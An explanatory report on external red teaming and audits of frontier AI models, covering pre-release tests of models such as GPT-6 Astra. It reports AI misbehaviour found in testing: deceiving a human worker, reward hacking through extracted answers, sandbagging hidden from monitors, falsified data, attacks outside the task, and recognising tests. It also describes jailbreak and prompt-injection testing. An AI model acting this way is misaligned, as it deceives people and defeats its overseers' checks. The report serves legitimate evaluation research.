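# External red teaming at frontier AI developers and how it differs from an independent audit

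## What external red teaming is and what an audit is

In external red teaming, people from outside the company that developed an AI model act as adversaries and try to make the model fail. They may try to coax weapons advice out of it, get around the filters that should block such advice, or see what harm it can do when given tools. Red teaming of this kind is one part of external testing, which includes any examination of a model or its safeguards by outsiders. Developers mostly arrange this work through negotiated agreements. They then report it in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

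An audit is more demanding than external red teaming. The auditor works to criteria set in advance, has a right to see evidence, and must state a conclusion to someone other than the company being audited.

A developer can give outside testers extensive access to a model and still require approval of what they publish. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers), a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This was much more than outsiders got three years earlier. But METR noted at the start of its summary that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required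 review and approval of the post before publication.

External red teaming gives readers some evidence about one model at one moment, from a competent outsider. That evidence is useful, but it doesn't assess the company as a whole, and it covers little of what the company does with a model before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it is moving towards offering the deeper kind of examination it recommends, but its point about timing still holds.

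### The terms

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 uses an existing definition of red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes how more than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, attacked successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024. Such work can prove that a safeguard is breakable but not that it is secure, because a red teamer who fails has shown only that they did not find a way in with the time and access they had.

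A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including things the developer wouldn't let customers use it for. METR's time-horizon test, for instance, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Evaluators who work on dangerous subjects often want a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered.

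A safeguard test leaves the protections on and checks whether refusals, filters and monitors hold up under attack. Most safeguard tests are also red teaming. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Safeguard tests and capability tests can't replace each other, because flaws in the filters matter less when a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but safety depends almost entirely on the filters when it is strong enough.

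Expert probing relies on judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios, start to finish, on a helpful-only model before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice close to competent work. The panel's scores are informed guesses about that, because the exercise, as OpenAI describes it, did not involve observing novices.

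In a methodology review, outside reviewers examine the developer's own tests. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for harm to estimate how capable a malicious actor could make it in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated those runs, so OpenAI showed the reviewers its method and results over several weeks and collected their recommendations. It changed the process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the rest.

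Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another organisation that does this kind of work, divides these activities into generating facts and analysing evidence that somebody else generated. He counts capability evaluations and attacks on safeguards as fact generation, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level) as analysis. He doubts that one organisation needs to do both, because the skills seem so different. Someone reviewing evidence depends on what the company hands over, while someone generating facts may know a great deal about one test but nothing about how the company will use it.

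"Audit" describes the examiner's position as much as the activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it using two narrower terms, verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit may use both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The paper grades this assurance in levels, which depend on the access the auditor had and the work done.

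New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor must measure a specific bias metric. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk based on her team's study of assessment efforts, Miranda Bogen credits the law with producing results that people can compare across organisations. But she thinks it is poorly suited to finding unanticipated forms of discrimination, and reports a lot of debate over how informative the chosen metrics are.

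Auditors answer a question settled beforehand, while red teamers are good at finding questions nobody had asked, so an audit is not simply a better red-teaming exercise. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) suggests that outside examiners of AI might be better understood as scientists than as auditors, since their job is to advance understanding rather than to check a system against best practice. There was little settled practice to check against in 2023. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, accept that auditors need a meaningful set of safety and security standards.

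### From GPT-4 to METR's disclaimer

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and released it the following March. It engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The Financial Times (2023), which interviewed some of the group, reported that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months and that most of the interviewees earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that is between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. It acknowledged that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its choice of testers had probably influenced how they probed the model and interpreted its risks.

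One of the outside groups, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and gather money and computing resources without human help. ARC gave the model a simple program that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself, and set it tasks such as phishing a particular person or setting up a language model on a new server. In one trial, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

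The versions ARC tested were not the one OpenAI released. The final model had a longer context length and, in some cases, better problem-solving, both of which were relevant to the abilities under test. ARC had no access to that model and could not fine-tune the versions it did test for the task. This was the most prominent outside safety test of the period, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

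In July 2023, seven companies publicly committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitment applied to all major public releases of models more powerful than the frontier at the time, and the testing was to draw on independent domain experts. It was to cover subjects including biological and chemical risks, hacking, self-replication and bias. The companies also agreed to publish the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial testing. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of the signatories already ran internal exercises, but this was the first time all of them had agreed to let outsiders test models before release. Anderljung and colleagues counted 15 signatories later that year.

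The promise set no passing standard, named no examiner, and attached no consequence to a bad result. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

ARC's evaluation team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. By then it had also tested Anthropic's Claude, and people had started to describe it as an auditor. On 30 May 2024 its head of research, Beth Barnes, published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct them. She wrote that METR should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had instead run informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or collaborated on research.

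She gave three reasons. METR had done all of the work under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed to use its findings in release decisions. It had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and she cited OpenAI's own account of ARC's limits as evidence. All three objections concern the terms METR worked under, so better testers would not have resolved them.

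Some of the terms have since improved. METR began publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, and in early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment across four developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The 2024 statement is still the clearest account by an evaluator of why its own test was not an audit.

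### Who does the work

METR is one of a fairly small number of evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or review a developer's evidence. Several of the best known are nonprofits, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. Others sell their services. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI, and the consultancy Accenture now works as an evaluator for Anthropic, though the two companies already ran a joint business group. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Developers still recruit individual experts directly, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

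### Loose usage

Developers have used different names for the same work in system cards over the years. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI used "expert red teaming" for ARC's test and nearly everything else outsiders did. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the term was too broad and said it was working on clearer language, "especially to avoid false assurances", but it kept the term for consistency with what it had told its collaborators.

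By October 2024, OpenAI divided third-party assessment into three kinds: external red teaming to discover new risks, assessments by specialist bodies such as the government institutes, and independent research. Lama Ahmad, its red teaming lead, described this division at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). In November 2025, OpenAI published a new division into independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a frontier capability, methodology reviews, and expert probing. It put red teaming in a separate category, as work that stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies data for building new evaluations. Under this scheme, ARC's 2023 test would count as an independent evaluation, and much of what the 50 experts did looks like expert probing.

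OpenAI's current terms are at least usable, but the press tends to call every kind of external assessment an "audit". When Anthropic announced METR's new access, it called METR an evaluator that would publish risk assessments. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) described METR's team as there to "audit" the company's models and safety practices independently.

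A similar slip occurred in coverage of the accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026. By Anthropic's account, companies pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", so a company could keep the pledge without commissioning an audit. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, described the pledge as a commitment to independent external auditors.

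Bogen worries that if legislators require "red teaming" or "an audit" without deciding what they want from it, companies could point to some activity of that name without making the public any safer.

### Seven questions

Asking about the terms of a piece of outside work is therefore more useful than asking about its label. Anderljung and colleagues identified four things a developer must give up some control over for scrutiny to be independent: who does the work and how they are paid, its scope and methods, access, and what happens to the results. The definition of an audit adds the criteria and the conclusion. Together, these give seven questions.

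1. Who sets the criteria? New York's hiring law names what the auditor must measure. In most external tests of AI models the evaluator picks a measure, and the developer decides under its own safety policy what the score means.

2. Who sets the scope? A developer that controls it can put awkward subjects off limits. The choice need not be sinister to matter: OpenAI declared image capabilities and custom fine-tuning out of scope for its GPT-4 card, and chose which fields of risk to recruit experts in.

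3. What evidence can the examiner demand? ARC worked with the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave it. Whoever grants access holds, in Anderljung and colleagues' view, a de facto veto over the whole exercise.

4. Who pays the examiner, and who can dismiss it? OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors, some of whom decline, and states that no payment depends on the results. That leaves open whether a company will invite a harsh critic back. Formal audits have the same weakness. Enron's auditors failed to report its fraud, and Anderljung and colleagues put this down partly to their lack of independence from the company's management.

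5. What conclusion does the examiner owe? A financial auditor must give an opinion on the accounts. A red teamer can hand over a list of failures and go home.

6. Who receives the report? The GPT-4 testers reported to OpenAI, and METR had no right to take its early findings anywhere else. An auditor's conclusion has to reach someone outside the company, whether investors, a regulator or the public.

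7. What follows from an adverse finding? Bogen describes cases where an assessment turned up a problem and the people responsible found it interesting and carried on regardless. Her remedy is to spell out the consequences before the work starts. For METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude nobody had done so, and the developers were free to release whatever the results.

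## What outside testers examine before a model is released

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, SecureBio tested what the model could do in biology. SecureBio followed the usual steps of a pre-release test, in less time than OpenAI had agreed to give.

The developer and the outside tester first agree on the scope and dates. SecureBio bases its practices on AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public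 release.

The developer then gives evaluators access to the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during development), a helpful-only checkpoint, and two configurations with safeguards. OpenAI turned off its production filters for the capability tests. Some evaluators get less access. OpenAI also sometimes shares selected results of its own so that evaluators know where a new model has improved.

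The evaluator still has to get the model to do its best. A lot depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. The budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) matters too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tried. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a stripped-down harness can make a model look weaker than it is. The results of a four-day evaluation are therefore likely to be a lower bound on what the model can do.

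SecureBio then ran its tests and had experts read some of the output. In one test, the helpful-only version of Astra had to find a way around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Its response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both scoring criteria. But the expert reviewers found possible problems with efficiency and reliability that the score did not reflect, and they were unsure whether the approach would work in practice.

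After testing, the evaluator reports to the developer, which condenses the findings for its system card. SecureBio's work on Astra takes up a few paragraphs of that model's card. Some evaluators also publish their own full reports, usually after the developer has reviewed them. If the evaluator finds a weakness early enough, the developer can fix it and test again, a cycle Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR. However, four days leave little time for a second round.

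### The outside tests of Astra

Five named organisations and four unnamed ones tested Astra for the system card. One of them, Gray Swan, makes tools for automated red teaming. The figures in brackets are for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Tester | Domain | Version or set-up | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking | Astra in sealed-off systems without public internet | Solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware (34) |
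| SecureBio | Biology, capability | Pre-release checkpoint, filters off | 57.8% on a virology test |
| SecureBio | Biology, safeguards | Configuration with safeguards on | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse (66.2%); allowed 95.3% of benign ones (99%) |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final checkpoint | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (36 of 100) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Staying within the task | Simulated hacking tests | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with clearer instructions |
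| UK AI Security Institute | Whether monitors can rely on its reasoning | Short tests without tools | Controlled its written reasoning as instructed in 93% of samples (48%) |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in web pages, files and other content | Checkpoint with safeguards on | Estimated 8.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts (27.0%) |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | Test access with feedback on what blocked each request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

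Irregular's and SecureBio's capability scores went up because Astra is better at dangerous work, while an improvement on Gray Swan's test means Astra is harder to hijack.

### Hacking

In Irregular's largest test, a model must find and exploit flaws in real products. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, and its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. In a second test, of long, multi-step attacks, it solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top difficulty class.

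OpenAI's own experts got further than Irregular. They had Astra attack a hardened, widely used browser with up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety but gave Astra no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had one that worked on the official release. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. Both of OpenAI's criteria for that rating concern hardened targets, so the decision seems to have rested more on the in-house work than on Irregular's. The card doesn't give Irregular's budget, and the gap in results may just reflect how much effort each team put in.

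Other testers try to bypass the model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute did this for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Its expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many forbidden requests, and built custom software to strengthen it. According to OpenAI, the attack produced prohibited hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI concludes that a test with simple prompts would have supported only a narrower claim about resistance to such prompts.

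The four firms that tried to jailbreak Astra found no attack that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to make the model do something OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability remained under the attack. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Those searches used the model's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which the outside firms did not have.

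### Biology and chemistry

SecureBio's virology test consists of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. A model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, so Astra's score of 57.8% is well above expert level on this kind of question. SecureBio also gives models practical tasks, such as rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. On that task, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a launch candidate that beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. The helpful-only version of Sol found a way past certain DNA screening systems, though a malicious actor would find it inconvenient to carry out.

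A model that can answer questions correctly may still be unable to help a beginner through a long project. OpenAI uses expert probing to assess that ability. In structured surveys about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI's specialists distinguished between cases where the model gave real help with a step and cases where it gave a less useful summary. This method can find problems that a fixed set of questions misses.

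Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI rates biological and chemical risk as one category and uses its biology tests as the indicator for both, because it considers the potential harm from biology greater. None of the outside tests summarised in the Astra card measured chemistry separately.

### Autonomy and AI research

METR mainly tests whether a model could automate AI research, and so speed up the development of its successors, or copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on the previous one.

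The measure broke down with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tested the model on a suite that it had expanded in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would be used to grade it.

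METR's result depends almost entirely on how it scores the runs in which the model cheated. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those runs gives 71 hours, but it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and widens the confidence interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what the suite can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

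METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's own scores from other benchmarks, which the company had shared with METR.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR tested on its own after release. The newest report on the list, from September 2026, covers Claude Opus 5.5, which METR evaluated with Anthropic. It is the first on a Claude model since the April 2025 report on Claude 3.7.

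GPT-6 Astra isn't on METR's list, and OpenAI's card for the model doesn't describe any outside test of its ability to do AI research. Six organisations or groups of testers did cover hacking, biology, deception and safeguards. In the card, OpenAI bases its conclusion that Astra stays below the "High" threshold for self-improvement on its own five tests.

### Deception and hidden reasoning

Apollo Research looks for models that mislead the people who use or test them. One form of this is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where it could tell that a high score might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it had recognised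 a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure was 0% in the comparison samples. One would expect these scores whether GPT-5.5 was honest or behaved well because it suspected a test.

Apollo had three days with Astra, and access to its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo tested it in six artificial environments. In one, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data far less often than Sol had. But Astra's reasoning referred to being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

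The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a fully simulated environment, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 12% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside the task. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, the rate fell to 0.4%.

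Small changes in wording can therefore greatly change how safe a model looks. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute was still investigating how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. The institute warned against assuming that Astra can tell the difference, because models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting out of bounds.

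The institute separately tested abilities that could help a model escape monitoring. When solving maths problems without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra was also much better at controlling what its written reasoning looked like. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitors, but it didn't test whether Astra does so. It also couldn't complete its tests on longer tasks with tools.

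In June, METR wrote that it took some comfort from Sol's open cheating and attempts at concealment, because OpenAI had caught and reported them, which suggested that the company would catch worse behaviour too. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of internal use, and that Astra's chain of thought was less useful to monitors. Astra may simply be better aligned, as OpenAI believes, but the outside tests were too short to show whether it is.

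### What distorts a score

OpenAI's playbook divides evaluations by the claim they are meant to support. Some test whether a model can do something at all, some test how well its safeguards hold, and some compare models under equal conditions. Each type needs a different set-up. For example, using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fair, but may not show the full ability of any of them. OpenAI leaves tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, such as much of Apollo's work, for later. For the other evaluations, it names five hazards that evaluators should check for every time.

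The first is reward hacking, the cheating METR found in Sol. It had already inflated the estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successful runs and those that relied on reward hacking were excluded.

Refusals lower a model's score if they are counted as wrong answers. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, but 90% if every refusal counts as correct. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether the model beats the experts depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is the cautious choice. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, so the two organisations' numbers can't be compared directly.

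Contamination means that the model has seen the answers or can look them up. Astra got full marks on a test of exploiting known flaws in a browser component. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different, older one that it had memorized. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the perfect score, and built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

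Some tests are broken. OpenAI is retiring a protein test in which the model had to pick the one candidate out of five that binds to its target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true".

Sandbagging is the hardest of the five to check for, and it seems to be getting harder. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. This doesn't mean that Astra sandbags without being told to. But Apollo relied on reading GPT-5.5's reasoning to interpret its near-perfect scores, and that kind of check is less useful if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning.

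In the playbook, OpenAI says an evaluation report should include the budget, down to the number of attempts. Its Astra card three months later didn't give those details for Irregular or the four jailbreak firms. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

### What a clean result supports

Suppose red teamers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, and less when *p* is higher. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the chance of success per attempt.

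If the true success rate were 1%, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and software can make 300 attempts very quickly.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If the testers tried thirty variations on each of ten ideas, and variations on the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent attempts is closer to ten than to 300. For ten attempts, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26%. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones they tried, not attacks based on new ideas.

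Running a test more times can't rule out that a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Apollo ran Astra 20,000 times in a version of its research task where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, and saw no false labels. That puts the upper bound on the rate of false labelling at about 0.015% per run. Applying that bound outside the test assumes that Astra behaves the same way there. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked a decoy system that OpenAI had planted, but OpenAI writes that this doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings.

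Readers can't calculate even the simple bound for the four firms that found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra, because OpenAI hasn't published how many attempts the firms made. The result is still useful because the testers were experienced and had better feedback than an ordinary user gets. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, which he called "really good news".

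### What outsiders rarely examine

All of the outside tests in the Astra card examine the model or the safeguards around it. None examines OpenAI.

Information security is one gap. A thief who copied Astra's weights, the files that make up the model, could run it without the filters that outsiders had tested. OpenAI says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, restricts access to them and isolates its riskier research from the internet, but it doesn't report that anyone outside the company checked these protections before release.

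Internal use is another. OpenAI's staff used Astra as a coding agent before its public release, under monitoring that OpenAI itself designed and described. METR examines such monitoring systems in separate projects. In October 2026, seven weeks after Astra's release, METR's *Updates* announced that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

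Outside testers also report little about how the company makes its decisions. For Astra, an internal group at OpenAI made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. OpenAI had asked outside experts for advice on some of the threats involved, but it doesn't describe any outside review of the decision or of whether it had followed its own safety policy. METR came closest to such a review with Sol, when it gave its view on whether the model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. That view was only about the model, and OpenAI could have broken other parts of the policy without METR knowing.

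## Who is let in, and what they can see

OpenAI chose who tested Astra, which versions they received and how long they had. Other developers also decide these things for their own models, and those decisions explain much of what outside tests can't show.

### Ways in

Most organisations that test a model before its release do so at the developer's invitation. The developer picks a specialist in something it wants tested, such as SecureBio for biology, and negotiates the terms. It doesn't have to invite the specialist again. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the big AI companies can limit evaluators' access and stop working with them.

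Researchers can occasionally apply for access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to try its next frontier models, either to build new evaluations or to demonstrate under controlled conditions how the models could cause serious harm. Researchers could suggest their own subjects. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI said the programme didn't replace its formal safety testing or red teaming.

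Bounty programmes, which pay for reports of flaws, are open to many more people. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes public bounties as a source of many varied reports. The company relies on specialist teams to find subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

Government institutes get access through standing agreements that cover a series of models rather than a single launch. Anyone can test a public model without an invitation, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but by then the results can't affect the decision to release it.

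Most of the published detail about outside testing seems to come from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers have disclosed. Its only entry for Google DeepMind is from February 2024, when outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". xAI and Microsoft have agreed to let the US government's testing centre examine their models before release, but the centre has stopped publishing its research, so the public can't read what it finds.

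### The government institutes

The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American developers, though they do not include Meta.

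NIST, which houses CAISI, describes the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and in classified environments. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

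All of this is voluntary, and the centre's position is insecure. It still had no permanent legal standing in May, according to Tom's Hardware. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became its director in April and left after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the job. His successor resigned after a few months.

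By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about an informal reporting arrangement of this kind. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

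In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It still hadn't released the text on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check what developers had agreed to.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is better funded but depends just as much on developers' consent. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. It had given the model to similar American organisations for testing beforehand, but not to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute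 out of its pre-release evaluations.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who called the skipped tests a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity than the American centre. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The episode shows that a standing agreement doesn't guarantee access to the next model, though one missed model doesn't establish a policy, and UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at around the same time.

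### What each kind of access is for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. More of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with a complete description of the training data would still find it very hard to detect a hidden backdoor by sending prompts.

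The table below breaks the three parts down further. It also includes access to staff, which isn't a category in their taxonomy.

| Access | What is hard or impossible to establish without it |
|---|---|
| The model before release | What it can do, in time to affect the release |
| Filters turned off | What someone could get from the model after beating the filters |
| Helpful-only version | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
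| Fine-tuning | What the model could do if someone retrained it for harm |
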